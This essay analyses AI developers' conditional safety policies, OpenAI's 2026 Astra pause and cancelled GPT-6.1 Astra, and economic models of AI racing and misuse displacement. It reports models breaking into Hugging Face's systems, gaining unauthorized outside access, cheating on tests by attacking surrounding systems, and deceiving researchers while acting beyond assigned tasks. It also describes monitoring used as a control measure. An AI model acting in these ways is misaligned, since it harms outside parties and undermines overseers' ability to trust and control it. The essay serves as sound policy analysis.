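Anthropic's current clause has a different weakness, since a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty to match the others. If five competitors had highly capable models, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all five did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The promise becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier.

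In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. Instead of keeping fixed barriers to a release, he argued, the company would now make arguments it found reasonable and decide that the benefits exceeded the risks. But he credited the company with honesty, because he thought breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release.

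The best argument for making safety promises depend on rivals' behavior is that such promises are easier to keep. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure misleads the people who rely on it, including lawmakers who might otherwise have acted. If the company must publish its reasons for relaxing a promise, critics can examine and challenge them. Conditional promises could also help companies coordinate, because a developer that would never slow down alone may agree to do so if the others do.

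This defense is stronger for OpenAI's clause than for Anthropic's. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a standard, so outsiders will notice. Under Anthropic's new policy, some standards are goals that the company grades itself on, and there may be no single moment when it visibly breaks a promise. The company must still publish regular risk reports and admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they account for a small share of the total risk. Outside experts review those reports in some circumstances.

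### Astra in August 2026

Six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI gave the first real test of what happens when one leading developer slows down. In July, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped leading models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access until it could make each kind of work safe. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success.

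On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only the High level.

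The framework requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* says this may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking skill.

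A week later, on August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. The two companies' positions don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI had found gaps in the security of its own research systems, while Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the behavior that would call for a pause. But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

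OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to stop the work.

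These sacrifices are good evidence that OpenAI was serious about the pause. OpenAI was giving up some speed even after the pause ended, because a rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research.

It is less clear that the framework caused the slowdown. The threshold explains the restrictions on Astra itself, and Axios reported that the framework required them. But OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning in response to the Hugging Face breach, which would have been a serious embarrassment with or without a written policy. The risk of losing staff may also have mattered. Several people in senior safety roles had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought that even more researchers would have left without a pause. The framework probably most influenced which work OpenAI stopped and what had to change before that work could resume.

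OpenAI did not appeal to the competitor clause in any of its three statements on Astra from August 7 to September 1. But it did fail to update its framework as planned. In the framework, it had expected to make another update before any of its models became Critical, but on August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, it was still only planning the rewrite.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical and argued that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data contained some of the test, so it also tried the model on 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

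On September 3, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

### What the delay bought

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the older model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the public product's safeguards.

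Only some of these improvements came from the delay. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, some of which concern the earliest stage of training, so a good part of the improvement must predate August. The weeks of delay more clearly produced better isolation of the training systems, wider monitoring and time to test the safeguards.

OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, much of the danger came from running models internally without those safeguards.

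Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because it has to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On that view, even a short pause was long enough if the safeguards were ready. But OpenAI itself judged whether they were, while both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman thought the length and quality of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behavior internally.

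### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then went further and confirmed on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

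*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a milder description from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved in some areas but fell short on staying within what users had authorized and on how it reported its work. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up too easily when it runs into difficulty.

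OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a defect, whereas it had withheld voice cloning because the product worked so well. A rival that ships an equally capable agent doesn't necessarily ship the same defect. In the displacement formula, the withheld model's harm per use, h, may therefore be higher than the rival's, k, in which case restraint reduces harm even if every user moves to the rival. That benefit is lost if the rival's agent is just as deceptive and its developer hasn't noticed.

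Customers could also easily use other OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and the company had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. By mid-November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a customer waiting for GPT-6.1 in October waited at most about seven weeks longer for its successor.

### How long the delays lasted and what rivals did

The word "pause" covers several decisions of quite different lengths.

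| What OpenAI held back | When it resumed or released | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, after the July breach | By August 18 | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | August 28 | More than two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Unknown; 27 days after the first warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never | Cancelled; successor out by mid-November |

OpenAI had not announced a release date for GPT-6 Astra before August 7, so the 27 days may include time the company would have needed anyway. The delay could also have been longer than 27 days, because work had already slowed in July. The largest training run was for future versions of Astra, so any time lost on it would have affected later models more than the September launch.

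Rivals kept announcing models and updates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, the same day that Anthropic explained why it didn't need to pause, and put the weights online about two weeks later. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The three companies had presumably been preparing these updates for some time, so the timing doesn't show that they were taking advantage of OpenAI's delay.

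No company seems to have published evidence that customers left OpenAI because of the delays. Few probably did, since a customer who was using GPT-5.6 Sol in July could still use it in August, and nobody had come to depend on Astra. Withdrawing an existing product would have tested customers' loyalty much more. Companies that route requests to several developers' models could measure any switching daily, but with so many launches in one week they would struggle to isolate the effect of the delay.

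Astra's safeguards may have driven away more customers than its late arrival did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, but for companies that had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop. A business that runs long automated jobs has some reason to try a less cautious provider.

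The episode is therefore only a limited test of Anthropic's February argument. OpenAI slowed down while others moved forward, and still launched its most capable model within a month of its first warning. It evidently kept its place among the leaders and its ability to do safety research despite the short pause. Anthropic was worried about a pause with no clear end, which nobody has tried.

### Whether OpenAI's pause changed what others did

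Axios reported on August 18 that all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and described "pacing" as the blander word they had all settled on. It noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic had just explained why it saw no need to. The letter shows that the companies wanted to be seen as careful about speed, but it is weak evidence that any of them slowed down.

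In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to pace frontier AI development to reduce the risk of catastrophe. As Sunil summarizes it, he proposed independent monitoring of models during development, regulation of the whole industry and, finally, global regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him. Competitors including Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown, although Axios had described the whole industry as united behind the word "pacing" a month earlier.

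The essay came after OpenAI's pause, but the pause probably didn't cause it. In June, two months before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios. Amodei's proposal also fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't commit Anthropic to adopting them alone. OpenAI's pause may have made it easier for Altman to support the essay, since his company had just shown it was willing to slow down.

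The summer's security incidents better explain much of what followed. Every major lab had reported one, and each had its own reasons to talk about caution. Companies reacting to the same shock can look as if they are copying one another.

On September 29, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed an accord at the White House. It sets out four layers of controls on AI models but includes no penalties or limit on the speed of development. The cancellation is very unlikely to have led to the accord, because six companies and a government would need more than a day to negotiate it. The administration had also been working on a pre-release evaluation process for models since at least early August, when it briefed some companies on a draft.

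OpenAI may have had some influence on that process by telling the White House about Astra, which gave officials a concrete example of a company delaying a dangerous model. But no public evidence shows that the example changed the terms.

The accord is closer than the letter to a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer. If all six companies keep to the controls, none has to fear that the others will gain an advantage by skipping them. But a company that breaks the accord faces only embarrassment, and a developer that didn't sign doesn't face even that. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't solve the problem behind Anthropic's February decision. A company that wants to pause for a long time would still have to do so alone.

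Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a reminder that technology companies, rather than regulators, still decide what is safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who advocates a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but said it did little to ease his concerns. He thinks nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely, so the main danger remains after one cancelled launch.

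Pressure for more restraint has also continued inside the industry. In November, the press reported that some staff want models withheld. Employees can influence a company in ways a rival's example can't, because they can leave, and a lab that loses its safety researchers will find it harder to meet its own standards.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model can cause harm even if its developer withholds it from customers. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Hugging Face was not a customer of that model, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful provider.

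Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every case in which a model could use tools. The framework required full safeguards for a High model only before deployment, so a company could follow the rules and still run a dangerous model internally with weaker protection. The rules for Critical models close part of that gap, and Astra was the first model they applied to.

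What competitors ship makes little difference to this kind of risk. If OpenAI's model escapes from a test and attacks another company, that harm adds to anything a rival's model does. If OpenAI pauses to isolate its test systems, it prevents that harm even if no competitor pauses. The argument that someone else will ship the capability anyway is therefore a much weaker objection to pausing unsafe training than to delaying the sale of a product.

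A developer could also delay a launch for months while still using the model to write code and run experiments. The delay would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from the model itself. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said that the company wants development to be safe internally as well, but that it has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. She did not say in that statement whether staff kept using the model after the cancellation.

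Both companies have begun to treat internal use separately from public release. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The requirement covers, at a minimum, models that do large-scale research without human supervision. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It was still writing the framework that would apply this to its own runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with alignment tests and close monitoring for models that only its own staff can use.

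## What models of delay and competition imply

Nobody can observe what OpenAI's pause in developing Astra prevented, because OpenAI can't go back and develop it without the pause. In a mathematical model, a researcher can make that comparison by changing one developer's decision and keeping everything else the same. But the researcher also has to supply numbers that nobody has measured, so such models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what will happen.

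### Whom a delay slows down

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, may be able to steal the withheld model's weights, train a copy on its outputs, or use a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack those options. Opportunistic abusers misuse whatever is easy to get and don't look for a substitute.

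Suppose that adversaries and defenders without access each find a good enough substitute at a random time, and that their chance of finding one stays constant. In his illustrative baseline, Commey sets the adversaries' rate (λS) at 0.95 a year and the defenders' rate (λD) at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, a group's total is

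λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Someone who had the model from the start would get 1/ρ, or 2.86. Adversaries therefore lose 0.77 discounted years to the restriction and defenders lose 0.95, the opposite of what the developer wanted.

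These rates do not justify releasing the model, because after a year an adversary still has a 39 percent chance of having found nothing, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. For opportunistic abusers, who hardly search, the figure is close to 100 percent, so a release would give them the most that they don't already have.

Adversaries may also get more use out of the same model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but benefit five times as much from having one. After a year, a release would still add more to adversaries' capability than to defenders' (0.68 versus 0.61). Releasing weights is also irreversible, while a developer can lift a restriction that turns out badly.

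Commey compared four policies: permanent restriction, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any safeguards. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, restriction in 18.3 percent, and release with hardly any safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions he chose, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, restriction was best in 32.3 percent of cases and almost tied for first.

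The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the case for restriction more than the adversaries' speed did. Restriction was best in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 percent in the highest. It was best in 25.3 percent of combinations with the slowest quarter of adversaries and still in 12.9 percent with the fastest. So knowing that serious criminals will get a capability anyway isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

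Commey also gives a reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers. A company that keeps a model on its own servers earns subscription revenue whether or not the restriction gives defenders any time, so it may restrict more than is good for society. A company that publishes weights to undercut a competitor's product is biased toward restricting too little.

### Whether defenders finish first

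A defender-first window protects people only once the selected defenders have found and repaired flaws. Suppose a defender finishes this work at a random time, at a rate of μ per year. The defender gets a head start only if it finishes before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone, at time τ.

The chance that the defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversary still has nothing at time t is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up all the intervals from 0 to τ gives

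μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if both have unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release.

AISI found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months at hacking. As an illustration, if adversaries wait 5.5 months on average, the middle of that range, λS is 12/5.5, or about 2.18 a year. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, so a defender needs 4.8 months on average. A slow defender with a μ of 0.5 needs two years on average.

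| Time until public release | Chance of a head start, μ = 2.5 | Chance of a head start, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 48% | 14% |
| One year | 53% | 17% |
| No public release | 53% | 19% |

Z.ai gave its partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, which by this estimate was far too short for most of them. But extending the window beyond six months hardly helps, because by then the adversary has usually found a substitute. Faster repairs help much more. If the faster defender doubled its speed, to a μ of 5, its chance in a one-year window would rise from 53 to 70 percent. A developer that wants a defender-first window to work should therefore probably spend money on people who can write and install patches.

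The percentages are not very reliable, because the lag between two models' release dates is not the time an adversary needs to acquire a substitute. They might steal the weights long before an open-weight equivalent appears, or need months afterwards to get the hardware and learn to use it. Commey concludes that λS can't be determined from the evidence.

The assumption of a constant rate also matters, because it gives adversaries some chance of finding a substitute on the first day, when a rival has probably not built one yet. If every adversary instead got one after exactly 5.5 months, the chances for a one-year window would be 68 and 20 percent.

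Commey's model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a company publishes weights, both groups get them on the same day. An adversary then gains an advantage only if he had already obtained a substitute another way, such as by theft, or if he puts the weights to use sooner.

### How rivals respond to one developer's slowdown

People who consider restraint futile often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this model, partly because one side can influence whether the other races. The paper illustrates the dilemma with two countries that can each race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.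 Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both score higher if neither races than if both do.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to quantify how much influence one AI company might have. The paper models three developers in the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, not misuse by criminals. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

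Going slower gives safety research more time, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. But the developers also spend longer at each level, with a dangerous model already running. With Gan's baseline numbers, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the risk from the longer exposure.

A racing developer hurries anyway, for two main reasons. It considers only a third of the danger it adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals. It also wants the commercial prize for leading the industry, and arriving a year earlier multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

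Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. With N developers, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three developers, an r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set one pace for all three, nobody could get ahead and they would take account of all the danger. The hurdle would then be r alone, at 0.25 percent.

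In the model, racing developers use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent risk.

Gan then lets one developer slow down while the other two do whatever suits them best.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow equally |
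|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit achieves when it applies to every developer. Even so, a fall in the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent would be worth a great deal.

Most of that fall comes from the one developer's own restraint. Gan assumes that each developer creates a third of the danger, so a developer that nearly stops removes most of its own third. If the other two had stayed at 50 percent, the risk under his formula would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only the last four points.

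The rivals respond because the restrained developer has almost dropped out of the contest, so each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half. They now have more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes them more careful. But each month of head start also shifts the odds slightly more in an even contest between two developers than among three, which makes them hurry.

Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. If one of three developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so the others don't respond to a small slowdown.

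### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Most of the inputs to Gan's model are assumptions, as he makes clear. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan set the research share at 50 percent and then picked the value of κ that would make racing developers choose it. If a head start is half as decisive as he assumed, they put 8 percent into research and the risk is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they put everything except the safety share into research and the risk is 81 percent.

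Many people would consider a 75 percent risk far too high. Gan also tried 25 percent, which a common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. He did not report the effect of one developer's restraint in that case, but his formula would give a risk of about 18.5 percent if its rivals kept their pace. The reduction is again roughly 30 percent of what the common rule achieves. This proportion is more stable than the risk levels because it mostly reflects the assumption that one of the three developers causes a third of the danger.

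Some changes overturn the result. If developers learned nothing about safety over time, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, racing developers do not choose a 50 percent research share at any value of κ.

Safety improvements also lower risk less than they would at a fixed pace, because developers respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace, but developers would race faster, bringing it to 66 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

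Gan's most surprising result is that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real open releases come late and leave out some private research, and foreign rivals can read them. The model also doesn't include misuse.

### Where other racing models disagree

In Gan's model, every developer adds its own danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes instead that only the winner's conduct matters. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level. A team's enmity, e, is 0 if it doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers that as bad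 as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = m/(en), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, an m of 1 and maximum enmity, s is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. A team that commits to full safety will almost never win, so the risk stays at about 80 percent if the others carry on as before. If the others adjust as though only four teams were racing, they choose an s of 0.25 and the risk falls to 75 percent. Halving every team's enmity instead would reduce the risk to 60 percent.

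The careful team in this model is like Glover's chemist, because someone else does the dangerous work in its place. A restrained developer in Gan's model is more like a bandit who stays home. The right comparison depends on the danger. Escapes from developers' own tests add up, as in Gan's model. But if the first company to build a very powerful AI decides everyone's fate, only that company's safety matters.

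In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger also depends only on the leading firm, but the two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and becomes no less likely as that gap grows. If one of two equal firms stops and the other races on, the danger is the same as if both had raced. But the firm that stops may persuade the other to stop too.

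Whether it can depends on how high the risk is. In the model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are patterns of behavior that neither firm can improve on by changing its own behavior alone:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because neither would give up the extra profit.
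- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms can instead keep level with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.
- In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one example, the risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too, so it does better by racing. But if the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down, and both firms avoid the danger.

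One developer's restraint in this middle range works only if its rivals treat it as the start of a shared slowdown, so developers' expectations of one another matter as much as their incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about countries. OpenAI's August pause was too short to test whether rivals would have followed.

Secrecy lowers risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's. With two teams, an m of 1 and maximum enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent risk if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent if everybody knows all of them. The risk is higher in the second case because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for a time L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. When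 the risk is in the middle range, a long enough L makes cheating worthwhile.

The two results differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close can frighten them, but they never get the chance to see it slow down and respond by slowing down too. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. They suggest letting outside evaluators track what companies develop internally. What the companies reveal may also matter. News that a rival has slowed down should help, while news that it has nearly caught up could still have the effect Armstrong and colleagues feared.

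Even being able to see a rival stop doesn't always help. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms in that position, where stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, they race until a disaster occurs. If trust is moderate, initial improvements in detection speed can make matters worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

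The models agree more about the effect of the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Adding teams usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model too, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. One developer's restraint presumably matters less in such a crowded industry, unless it amounts to leaving the race.

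All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly, but people in an actual race may not. In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development that was faster and paid better. They often chose the unsafe option even when their personal risk could reach 90 percent. The experiment also found that falling behind drove unsafe development, so a developer that falls behind by slowing down alone may later be tempted to cut corners to catch up.

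### Displacement of crime and carbon emissions

None of the racing models measures how many users or offenders move to a substitute. Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, because people often object that better locks or street lighting only send criminals elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular situation. These evaluations contained 574 checks on whether crime had moved.

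Displacement appeared in 26 percent of those checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell where the measure didn't apply. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction. Later reviews had similar results. In studies of policing at crime hot spots, 62 of 78 tests found notable reductions, and where researchers checked for displacement, the benefits tended to spread instead. A review of 43 studies of larger areas also found that displacement was uncommon.

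The 26 percent is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it can't be used as d in the displacement formula. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and treats the numbers as a general guide. Still, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that determined offenders always find another way. Many offenders are evidently not that determined, or don't know exactly where the extra protection ends. Something similar may happen with AI if offenders know that some hosted models keep records and so avoid them all.

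Climate policy fits the formula better. When some countries tax carbon emissions and others don't, factories may move to the countries without a tax. Lower demand for fuel in the taxing countries can also reduce its price elsewhere, so other countries burn more. Economists call the resulting increase in emissions abroad carbon leakage and express it as a share of the reduction at home. Most model estimates are between about 5 and 25 percent, with higher figures for some heavy industries. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have generally found little leakage, although the EU gave many factories exposed to foreign competition free permits to keep them from leaving.

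At a leakage rate of 20 percent, a country that cuts 100 tons of emissions causes 20 more tons elsewhere, so global emissions still fall by 80 tons. Because the rate is the ratio of harm added elsewhere to harm avoided at home, it corresponds to dk/h in the displacement formula. One country's restraint would increase global emissions only if leakage exceeded 100 percent, and the usual estimates are far below that.

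AI use probably shifts elsewhere more easily than burglary or steelmaking does. A burglar who avoids one street has to find another house he can get into. A steelmaker needs years to build a plant abroad, and existing plants there have limited capacity. Someone refused by one AI model can try another within a minute, and a business can often switch providers by changing a few lines of code. Commey points out that weights are easy to copy worldwide and that one person's copy leaves no less for anyone else. An open-weight substitute therefore can't run out, although there may be too few computers to run it.

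Those computers are sometimes an obstacle. According to Commey, the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3. A fraudster who wants help with phishing emails can run the small model at home, but to use Kimi K3 he would most likely have to go through a company that hosts it and can monitor him.
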